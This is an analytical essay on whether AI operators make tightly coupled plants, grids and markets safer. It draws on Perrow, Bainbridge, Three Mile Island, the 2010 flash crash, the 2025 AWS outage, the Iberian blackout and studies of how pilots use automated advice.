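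Fast automatic actions can also tighten coupling. A relay that disconnects a generator in a tenth of a second shifts its load onto neighbouring generators just as quickly, before anyone can intervene. Owners may also use up the time the machine has gained. If they run the plant harder, so that damage comes after three minutes, the machine again has two minutes to spare, but a crew that needs eight minutes can no longer save the plant if the machine fails.

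*Accidents, Normal* gives reasons to expect owners to do this. Tight coupling often makes a plant cheaper to run, and competition pushes companies to run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger." Canadian reactors reportedly tolerate more mistakes than American ones but are far less efficient. Perrow's book describes a similar effect in skiing, where better equipment and safer slopes attracted novices, who had more accidents and ran into experienced skiers. It also describes how the captain of the tanker Torrey Canyon took a riskier passage to save about six hours. When he ordered a sharp turn away from the rocks, the ship did not turn because he had left the steering on automatic.

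These examples show that people sometimes use up a safety margin, but they don't always. In air traffic control, new technology loosened the coupling by allowing controllers to keep aircraft in separate lanes.

Rivalry can use up a safety margin even when nobody is seeking a profit. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that automation could give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis by processing warnings and passing on orders faster. But they expect the need to fight at machine speed to raise the risk of unintended escalation. They also think governments that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a first strike will accept riskier automation.

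### When corrections arrive late

A simple equation shows when fast correction steadies a system and when it makes things worse. Let *x* be an error, such as the distance of a water level from its target. A controller measures the error and, after a delay *τ*, pushes back with strength *k*:

*rate of change of x now = −k × (x at a time τ ago)*

The error always dies away if there is no delay, but a delayed controller responds to an earlier error that may since have shrunk, so it overcorrects and the level overshoots its target.

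At the limit of stability, the swings neither grow nor shrink. In a steady swing, the rate of change at any moment is proportional to the error a quarter of a cycle earlier, with the sign reversed. This matches the equation if *τ* is a quarter of a cycle, so a full cycle lasts 4*τ*. The constant of proportionality is then *k* = 2π/(4*τ*), which puts the limit at *kτ* = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die away if *kτ* is below this limit and grow if it is above.

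A controller with a delay of one second and a strength of 1 per second has *kτ* = 1. It is stable, and each swing is about 22% as large as the one before. If another supplier installs an identical controller on the same quantity, and neither controller takes the other into account, their corrections add up and *kτ* becomes 2. The swings then nearly double in size about every four seconds, even though each controller would pass any test that examined it separately.

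If both controllers halve their delay, the total falls to 1 and the pair is stable. But a shorter delay also lets an engineer make each controller stronger while keeping it stable on its own. If both suppliers use that margin to double the strength, the total returns to 2, and the swings now double about every two seconds.

An AI operator can shorten only the part of the delay spent deciding. If a crew takes 60 seconds to decide and a valve takes 20 seconds to move, a machine that decides in one second cuts the total from 80 seconds to 21, and going below 20 would require a faster valve.

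The equation also assumes that the controller pushes in the right direction. If it pushes the wrong way, the error grows whatever the delay, and a quicker response makes it grow faster. With a correction strength of 1 per second, the error doubles every 1.2 seconds if the delay is one second, and every 0.76 seconds if the delay is a tenth of a second. Real plants are more complicated, so the figure of 1.57 won't apply exactly, but strong, late or misdirected corrections can destabilize them too.

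### Emergency cooling that people cut back

At Three Mile Island, the injection pumps started automatically, without any diagnosis, and were stopping the failure until the crew cut them back. This seems a good reason to prevent operators from interfering.

Perrow gives the case against doing so. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox, and at least one at the NRC, shared the operators' fear of filling the circuit completely. The later instruction to leave injection running also proved dangerous at another plant. Perrow doesn't name the plant or describe the danger, so this is weak evidence of how often the new rule would do harm. But it does suggest that neither "cut back when the pressurizer fills" nor "never cut back" is right in every accident.

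A rule that kept the pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point would handle both cases better. The pumps would have stayed on at Three Mile Island, but operators could still stop them once the circuit was full of cool water. Checking this condition requires only pressure and temperature readings, so a machine could do it continuously and restart the pumps if the water came too close to boiling. The rule would still depend on reliable instruments and on engineers having chosen the right condition.

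Safety equipment can also cause a failure by itself. Perrow cites a Ranger space probe that had no power left when it reached the Moon because of a short circuit in a testing device that engineers had added for safety.

### Programs that sold faster as prices fell

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly wrote the official report.

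At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose computers were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it was misleading, like the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island.

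At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, so the pause probably helped by interrupting the selling and giving buyers time to place orders.

In the futures market, then, automation both spread the failure and stopped it. Individual shares kept falling, partly because many firms had also set their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far. These pauses protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

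One market calmed down after a pause that applied to everyone, but separate pauses made another worse. Regulators soon required American exchanges to pause trading at the same time. The first version of the rule covered shares in the S&P 500 and stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Automatic repairs that collided

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that interfered with each other while updating the internet address of a database service.

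One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan for directing requests to machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. AWS ran the copies independently in separate places so that the service could survive the loss of one. On the night of the outage, they interacted as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It was, so the Enactor began work, but it met unusual delays.
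2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The faster Enactor then began deleting old plans.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that was now out of date.
5. The faster Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now the plan in force. The database service was left with no address at all.

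The deletion also blocked every Enactor from making further updates, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the problem and just over two and a half hours to restore the address by hand.

Automation spread the failure again the next morning. New machines were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed automatic health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. As they alternately failed and passed the checks, other programs took them out of service and put them back. This overloaded the health-checking system, and its delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more working capacity. The connection errors ended after engineers switched the failover off.

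Automation therefore spread this failure, and people stopped it. But an outage report covers only the occasions when automation went wrong. AWS says the same system maintains hundreds of thousands of address records and handles hardware failures as they occur, work that people could not do quickly enough. AWS still disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until engineers corrected the fault.

### Protection that spread a blackout

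The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved both harmful automatic actions and a lack of useful ones. It left more than 50 million people without power, some for as long as 16 hours.

The main problem was high voltage. Some equipment on an electricity grid produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, and other equipment absorbs it, which lowers the voltage. Power lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded.

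In the half hour before the blackout, the grid had two episodes of oscillation, in which power and frequency swung back and forth. According to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), operators responded by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines, reducing exports to France, and switching off some of the coils that absorb reactive power. This damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Bialek names the overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as a direct cause of the blackout, so the interaction is a good example of Perrow's interactive complexity.

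The final collapse took less than half a minute. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
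| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding is under way |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Automatic protection drove this sequence. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing it. The voltage then rose at neighbouring plants, and their relays disconnected them too. Each disconnection protected local equipment but raised the voltage further at the plants still connected.

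The relays were also responding to voltages that operators in the control centre could not see. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, report that the main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer disconnected. That was below the usual European limit of 420, and well below the 435 that Spain allowed. But a relay often responds to the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer.

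Next, automatic load shedding pushed the voltage in the wrong direction, so acting faster would not have helped. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and the standard remedy is to disconnect some customers so that demand matches supply. The Spanish and Portuguese schemes worked as designed. But customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too, and Bialek explains that disconnecting it raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

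Different automation might have prevented the blackout. Spanish operators connected the absorbing coils by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the coils' capacity was in use. Citing ENTSO-E's full report, Albustami and Taha say manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic voltage control could have limited the rise. They built a program that predicts which relays would trip after an event and looks for a fast adjustment to prevent those trips. On four simulated test grids, the adjustments prevented further trips whenever the program predicted that they could. This supports the hopeful argument, although the researchers designed the program after learning how the blackout had spread.

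The parties disagree about who was to blame. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that plants disconnected when the voltage was still within the permitted range, and that conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It has an interest in saying so, and in April 2026 the Spanish competition regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings did diverge from the requirements, but it also criticized the manual operation of the coils and the small gap between Spain's voltage limit and the level at which generators disconnect. Power Magazine notes that some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, the same level that the grid could reach under Spanish rules, which left no margin for any controller to use.

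Market prices may also have made separate plants act together. A committee of the Spanish government found that solar output dropped suddenly at about 10:30 that morning, with no change in the weather to explain it, and that the voltage rose. The committee considers the most likely reason to be that prices had just turned negative, so producers were earning money by generating less. If a hundred plants respond to the same price at the same moment, their responses add up to a single correction a hundred times as strong.

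### Can one operator be both central and local?

Tight coupling requires central authority, while complexity requires local judgement. Perrow doubted that any organization could provide both, because operators cannot obey orders without question and also be free to disregard them.

Perrow found this conflict in several industries. In the space program, some engineers wanted to give as many tasks as possible to machines and ground controllers, because people close to a problem could not act fast enough. In chemical plants, operators sometimes overrode the central automatic system and shut down affected sections by hand. His conclusion about the two requirements was that "we could not find a way to have both."

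Perrow's chart placed power grids among the tightly coupled but linear systems, for which central control should be enough. The Iberian blackout suggests that grids have since become more complex. Bialek points out that software now controls much of what the physics of heavy rotating machines used to determine, and that engineers do not fully understand some of the resulting interactions.

An AI operator might escape the dilemma because Perrow's reasons for it are mostly human limits. A manager cannot absorb every reading, a technician cannot see the whole plant, and messages between them take time. A machine could read every instrument and operate any valve, so it would have both the wide view and the local detail. This is plausible for a single plant with good sensors and one owner. At Three Mile Island, the clues were all in one building, but no one person put them together in time.

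It is much less plausible for a grid. Rooftop solar systems in Spain were largely invisible to the grid operators, and Bialek says the causes of many disconnections are still unknown because so few measurements exist. An AI in the control centre would have lacked those measurements too. The plants also belonged to many companies, which paid no penalty for absorbing too little reactive power. A better operator can't decide which company should risk its equipment to protect everyone else's.

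Copies of an AI, one at each site, could react faster than a distant control centre and keep working if the connection failed. But they could interfere with one another, as AWS's Enactors did, if one copy acted on older information than the rest. Making each copy check with the others before acting would prevent such conflicts, but would add delay and make every site depend on the network.

In his 1981 article, Perrow asked whether the nuclear industry should connect its plants, laboratories and regulators more closely so that warnings would travel faster. He thought the volume of signals would overwhelm these organizations, whereas loosely connected ones absorb information and pass on a summary. AI weakens this objection because it can read far more than people can. An AI system that only reads from every plant also adds little coupling, but it becomes dangerous if it can send commands to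 all of them at once.

One compromise is to divide the work by time. A central program like Albustami and Taha's could calculate, minutes ahead, which failures would be dangerous and set limits for each site. Fast local devices would then act within those limits without waiting for orders. This arrangement combines central authority with local speed, but it provides local judgement only if something at the site can also recognize a problem that the centre did not foresee.

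### Pauses, isolation and load shedding

A fast automatic response can also gain time for a slower, better decision by stopping a process, isolating the failing part, or reducing the system's load.

| Measure | Where it helped | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The futures market in 2010 | The process cannot wait |
| Isolation | The rest of Europe during the Iberian blackout | The isolated part was supporting its neighbours |
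| Load shedding | AWS's recovery in 2025 | The load was helping to keep the system stable |

Pausing is the simplest response because it requires no diagnosis, but it suits only processes that can stop. A market can close for five seconds without harm. But a reactor keeps producing decay heat after it shuts down, and a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. Operators of these systems can pause only some actions, such as planned maintenance or software changes.

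The Iberian blackout stopped spreading when the lines to France automatically disconnected, and the rest of Europe continued operating without significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Inside Spain, the same kind of automatic disconnection spread the failure, because the plants that disconnected had been holding down the voltage at nearby plants, whereas the rest of Europe could manage without Spain and Portugal.

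Hidden connections can let a failure spread between systems that were meant to be isolated. AWS divides its service into regions, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them during the outage. But some customers of its Redshift database in every region could not sign in for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift rely on a service in the failed region. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which shares out requests between machines, can remove when health checks fail. This would cap *k* in the equation. The limit would also slow down a correct response, but it would give engineers time to stop a mistaken one.

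Load shedding works when a system is overloaded. After AWS restored the database address, the program that managed its servers had so many connections to renew that they expired before it could finish, and each failure added more work. Suppose such a program can process 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. With 2,000 in the queue, most will expire before the program reaches them, and if they all rejoin the queue, it may never catch up. If engineers admit only 400 at a time, each batch takes four minutes and the backlog clears in 20. AWS's engineers limited incoming requests and restarted selected machines at 4:14 a.m., and the program had recovered by 5:28.

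They had no established procedure for this and had already tried several other remedies. An AI operator might have recognized the overload sooner, but it would also have needed to know that the load was the problem. In Spain, shedding load was the wrong response because the demand was helping to hold the voltage down.

Pausing has an advantage when an operator can't tell what is wrong, because even an unreliable alarm can justify a pause that does little harm. Suppose only 1% of a detector's alarms are real, as in the earlier example of the chemical plant's novelty detector. If a pause would prevent the accident, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile as long as each pause does less than 1% as much harm as the accident would. But that detector would raise more than five false alarms a day. A market might tolerate five brief pauses a day, but a chemical plant that stopped and restarted that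 often would lose much of its output, and something could go wrong at each restart.

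## Do people understand failures better with an AI adviser?

An AI operator can diagnose the fault and leave the decision to the crew, who can reject its advice or take over from it. Nuclear plants accepted diagnostic computers only as advisers of this kind. The arrangement works if people can recognize bad advice and can still run the plant when the machine can't.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation weakens both abilities. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operators. The rest includes most emergencies, so operators must handle the hardest cases without the practice they used to get from easier ones.

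Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year and five crews, so each crew handles 40. If a machine handles 99% of the disturbances, two a year remain. Each crew then faces one about every two and a half years, and it is likely to be a kind the designers could not solve.

### What a crew loses

Operators need practice to take over a plant. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine run the plant may control it like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings.

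Understanding a failure requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge thought that operators would understand and remember little of what they learned in a classroom unless they also did practical exercises. She worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

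Finally, operators need to know what the plant is doing now. Before automation, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in a hurry must decide with very little information.

Three Mile Island supports only part of this argument. Brian Mehler needed time to catch up before he found the leaking relief valve, as Bainbridge would have predicted, but he then understood the plant's condition better than the crew who had watched it from the start. So an operator whom the AI has kept out of the work may sometimes have an advantage, because he has no mistaken explanation to defend.

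Watching the machine is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

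Bainbridge's deeper objection was that people cannot verify a computer's decisions as it makes them, because owners install it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. People can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the owners chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should decide when the computer is wrong.

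Her paper is an argument supported by small studies, and she was writing about computers that followed fixed rules. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Technicians who supplied the data

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied technicians who repaired equipment with the help of an expert system. The technicians took measurements and entered answers to the program's questions, and the program produced a diagnosis.

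Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) report in *Behind Human Error* that this way of working proved "very brittle" when a case had complications. A case might differ from what the designers had assumed, the technician might follow an instruction incorrectly, or the program might contain an error. A technician who passively answered the program's questions could not correct any of these problems. One who wanted to steer the repair had to diagnose the fault separately, because the program did not involve him in its reasoning.

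Steering can also fail. In real and simulated nuclear accidents, some operators kept following written instructions after the situation had changed. Others saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by overlooking a side effect. Telling operators to trust the instructions less would reduce the first kind of mistake and probably increase the second.

Woods and colleagues call the resulting position a double bind. Operators are responsible for the outcome, but the machine effectively controls the diagnosis. They are at fault if they reject advice that turns out to be correct or accept advice that turns out to be wrong. People can also blame them if they rightly distrust the advice but then fail to solve the problem themselves.

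Staff at a nuclear plant did something similar, without any computer, after the Three Mile Island accident. Their managers required them to follow every written procedure word for word, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Official changes took a long time, so the staff developed an unofficial way of working, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said." If a crew treated an AI adviser this way, the plant's records would wrongly show that they were following the AI's advice.

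### Pilots and a poor suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how advice changes people's decisions when it is good and when it is poor. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute simulated flights around storms. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program:

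- In the sketching version, the pilot drew routes and the computer calculated fuel, time and suitable altitudes.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route at the start, before the pilot had asked for one.

Ten pilots used each version, and all worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten made the same choice as the computer, whether or not they had seen its suggestion.

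| Case | Quality of the computer's route | Automatic | On request | Sketching only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to a storm | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | Best direction, with helpful winds | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | Poor, between two severe storms | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Shortest, but with a storm moving towards it | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The computer clearly helped in the second case. Four of the pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the wind map, so they did not know they would face a headwind in the south.

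In the third case, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain. It proposed an eastern route through a gap between two large storms over Texas, although such storms change quickly and could have closed the gap. Four pilots accepted this route when it appeared automatically, compared with one who chose it unaided. With numbers this small, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the version had no effect.

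The pilots' behaviour is more informative than the totals. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group, so they did not simply trust the computer. Several considered a western route, saw moderate turbulence near its end, and rejected it. That left only the eastern route, so they took it without examining it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

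The first case suggests why sketching helped. To draw a route, pilots had to zoom in and choose each leg, and at one point this showed them how close the next leg would pass to the storm. Six of the ten chose to stay farther away. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map and thought it was fine. They had the same weather data, but nothing made them check how close the route came to the storm.

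Some pilots who did the work by hand still planned poorly. One pilot in the sketching group picked the same dangerous gap in the third case because he chose his route one leg at a time and never compared the two directions as a whole. Another flew around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible route.

Whether the advice was worth having depends on how often it was good and how serious each mistake was. Automatic advice improved the choices of four in ten pilots in the second case and worsened the choices of three in ten in the third. If the mistakes in the two cases were equally serious, the advice would be worthwhile as long as it was good more than 43% of the time. But the mistake in the second case wasted a little fuel, while the mistake in the third could have endangered the aircraft. If the mistake in the third case were 100 times as serious, the advice would have to be good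 about 99% of the time.

The pilots' errors came from the order in which they saw information. Today's AI would not remove that effect, although it is far better at weighing uncertain forecasts than a planning program from the early 1990s. It would also make poor suggestions rarer, so pilots would have less practice rejecting them.

### Other ways to give advice

The simplest change is for the adviser to offer a solution only when people ask. Layton and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect this to help much. Three in ten pilots took the poor route when the system suggested routes only on request, compared with four in ten when it suggested them automatically.

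The adviser could instead show people the evidence and let them draw the conclusion. This would keep them involved, but some members of the sketching group overlooked the wind even though they had all the evidence. Other pilots planned the first part of a flight with the forecast weather instead of the current weather, apparently without realizing which map was on the screen. Layton and colleagues recommend choosing a few important displays, combining related data, and warning users about critical information they have not looked at.

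Bainbridge also doubts that displays should be as easy to read as possible. People remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning. If a screen shows the state of the plant so clearly that operators don't need to think, they may react quickly but learn little that would help them when the screen is wrong or missing.

Explaining how the equipment works may help more than giving better instructions. In an experiment by Smith and Goodman that Woods and colleagues describe, people assembling an electrical circuit made fewer errors when the instructions explained how each step related to the circuit's structure and purpose than when they only listed the steps. Someone who knows what a step is for can notice when it hasn't worked. The task was planned and had a known answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about emergencies.

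A more radical change is to have the machine criticize the person's diagnosis instead of offering its own. Woods recommended this in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985, partly because of studies of people who went to a computer centre for help. The better meetings were those in which the adviser and the person worked out together what the problem was. In the unsatisfactory ones, the adviser asked for some facts and gave an answer, which often solved the wrong problem. Woods noticed that expert systems behaved much like the advisers in the unsatisfactory meetings.

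At Three Mile Island, an AI critic could have pointed out that if the relief valve was closed, as the crew believed, the pressure should have stopped falling and the drain pipe should have cooled. Neither had happened. This check, roughly the one Mehler made, would have tested the assumption the crew had stopped questioning. It would also have avoided the problem in the pilots' third case, because a critic that doesn't propose a route gives people no default to fall back on.

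But a critic can miss problems if its own understanding of the situation is poor. If the flight planner had criticized routes instead of suggesting them, it would still have treated the forecast as certain and would not have flagged a route through the gap between the storms. Woods bases his case for critics on reasoning and on how people advise one another, and he gives no measurements of how much critics improve decisions.

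### Stating uncertainty

An adviser can also give each possible diagnosis a probability, so that people know when to doubt it. Woods pointed out that an operator can't decide what to do from these probabilities alone. The most likely fault may be harmless and a less likely one disastrous. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a faulty gauge at 90% and the chance of an open relief valve at 10%. If ignoring an open valve would do a thousand times as much harm as closing off a healthy one, the crew should close off the valve even though it is probably fine.

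The probabilities also need to be right. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, separates how certain a person or computer is from how well that certainty matches the truth, which he calls calibration. One of his measures of poor calibration is

*sum of q × log(q ÷ p)*

where *p* is the probability the adviser gives to each state of the plant and *q* is the correct probability. If the two always agree, the result is zero. If the adviser gives a probability of zero to something that can happen, the result is infinite.

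That infinite penalty reflects a real danger, because under the usual rule for updating probabilities, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. A diagnostic program with a fixed list of faults in effect gives every other fault zero probability. The manufacturer's training did the same with the possibility that a reactor could be losing water while its pressurizer was full.

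Missing evidence should also make an adviser less certain. When a tube bursts inside a steam generator, crews usually recognize the fault quickly because radiation appears in a part of the plant that should have none. Woods and colleagues consider a case where a power failure has disabled the radiation monitors. The early readings then fit several other leaks too, and crews need much longer to find the right one. An adviser could help by listing the possible leaks and telling the crew to watch for an unusually high water level in one steam generator, which eventually identifies the burst tube.

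### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time on every shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately.

Practice on known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and learning to recognize standard patterns does not teach people to reason about new ones. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to focus on general strategies, using faults known to the trainer but not the trainee. She also found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the control room for their intelligence.

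Simulators that combine faults at random could reduce this problem, because they produce situations that even the trainer has not seen. Operators would regularly practice working out what is happening when no procedure fits, which is the task that automation leaves to them, though only in situations that the simulator's physics can reproduce.

Owners may find the cost of training hard to justify. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. An owner who buys an AI operator to save on staff would have to spend some of the savings preparing people for events that may never happen.

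### Is there time to check an explanation?

Advice helps only if people can use it before the damage is irreversible. For an AI that diagnoses while people decide, the race becomes

*time for the AI to diagnose + time to read + time to check + time to act < time to irreversible damage*

A faster AI shortens only the first term. Sheridan noted in 1984 that expert systems were first used for unhurried work, such as medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting, and that engineers were planning to use them in nuclear plants and for gas-well blowouts, where there would be much less time.

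People read at about 240 words a minute. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout took 27 seconds, so an operator who did nothing else could have read about 108 words. The crew at Three Mile Island had almost two hours and could have read a long report.

Checking an AI adviser's diagnosis usually takes longer than reading it. The language-model agent that traced a failure in an online shop made 31 queries before it named the cause. If an engineer spent 20 seconds checking each query, the review would take more than ten minutes. That is reasonable for an outage that lasts hours, but the faults in the hardest live test lasted only 4 to 12 minutes.

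Some diagnoses are much easier to check than to find. An adviser at Three Mile Island could have told the crew that the water in the reactor was boiling, and anyone in the room could have confirmed this with a steam table within a minute. The crew could also have tested a diagnosis of a leak, without needing it explained, by closing the block valve and watching the pressure.

Explanations that depend on hundreds of weak signals are harder to deal with. Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if other methods would work better. Otherwise someone who disagrees with the result cannot find the step where the disagreement begins. An owner who insists on this gives up some of the speed and breadth that made the AI attractive. (Some companies had a less respectable reason for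 leaving out explanations. Woods met developers who feared that competitors could use them to copy the product.)

### When people should leave the loop

If people cannot check the advice in time, it may be better not to ask them to. Bainbridge accepted this for plants where failures can develop within a few seconds. She argued that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and an accident would be unacceptable.

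The strongest case for excluding people comes from Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, where trained operators cut back the automatic pumps that were supplying water their reactors needed. Experiments also show that a person and a computer sharing a task can do worse than one of them alone. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, the pair did worse than a person alone because the operator made all the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. In another study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Machines seem most useful when people are overloaded, yet a further study found that people left work to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

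A short calculation shows when a human check is worthwhile. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and *s* the share of its right answers that people spoil by overruling them. A check improves the overall result only if

*(1 − a) × c > a × s*

Suppose people correct 40% of the wrong answers and spoil 3% of the right ones.

| How often the AI is right | Result without a human check | Result with one |
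|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 91.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 62.8% |

People can make a very good AI's diagnoses worse even if they rarely overrule it wrongly. But in a normal accident, the value of a human check depends on the AI's accuracy on novel fault combinations, not its average over all faults. An AI that is right 99% of the time overall might be right only 40% of the time on these combinations, in which case a human check would help a great deal.

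Layton and colleagues' experiment supports keeping people involved. With automatic suggestions, all ten pilots kept the good direction in the second case, and six of the ten avoided the dangerous route in the third, which a fully automatic planner would have taken every time. Human administrators also did far better than the best automated system at safely repairing live databases, though AI has been improving quickly at such work.

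An owner can automate particular decisions and still keep a crew in the plant. An automatic rule could control the injection pumps, for example, while the crew diagnoses the leak. Automation suits decisions for which engineers can write down the right answer in advance and have good reason to trust it.

By the same calculation, operators who lost practice would get worse results, mainly in the novel cases. If operators who seldom handle faults could correct only 20% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 40%, the result in the novel cases would fall from 62.8% to 50.8%. In the routine cases, where the AI is right 99% of the time, it would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, so an owner looking at the record of routine cases would hardly notice the decline.

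## What new failures does an AI operator bring?

An AI operator is one more part of the plant. It needs software, power, sensors and a connection to the controls, and each of these can fail or interact with other parts in ways that nobody planned.

Perrow made this point about safety devices in general, warning in *Normal Accidents* that a safety system may make a problem worse while nobody knows what the problem is. He drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced potential common-cause failures to complexity that engineers had added to their designs, often to prevent such failures. The remedies proposed up to then all added more components. Sagan, a scholar of nuclear weapons accidents, argued that redundancy can also backfire because people take less care when they think somebody else is checking.

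Yet some added safeguards have made dangerous systems safer, as new technology did in air traffic control. Perrow also describes DuPont's nineteenth-century explosives works on the Brandywine River, which had flimsy walls on the river side so that the frequent blasts would vent over the water, away from the neighbouring sheds.

An AI operator reads every instrument, any of which it could misread, and can move valves, so it can affect the plant in many more ways than a simple barrier such as a wall. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, expect that giving AI a broader role will make systems harder to understand and normal accidents more common. They point to the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings as they learned how a plant responded. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, start swinging violently,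 and then settle down again. While the plant was steady, its readings carried too little information to keep the settings correct, so the settings drifted. The swings then supplied the missing information. Designers could not predict this behavior because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant.

### How an AI operator could cause an accident

An AI operator may act on a false sensor reading. It can compare each reading with many others, but this works only if the sensors fail separately. Suppose three sensors measure a water level, and two of them share a power supply that fails, so that both read full. An AI operator that uses the majority reading would discard the correct one and could shut off the pumps within a second. A human crew would probably take some minutes to act on the same mistake, and might notice it in that time.

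An AI operator may also reach a wrong diagnosis that looks coherent. Williams and Yampolskiy compare this with experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The left hemisphere confidently made up reasons for the right hemisphere's actions, which it had no information about. They argue that an AI that reports only that a malfunction occurred is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading account of it. But they cite a study in which a simulated household robot explained its own failures with about 90% accuracy, and the explanations helped inexperienced users correct them. Explanations are therefore useful on average, although a wrong one may look as plausible as a correct one.

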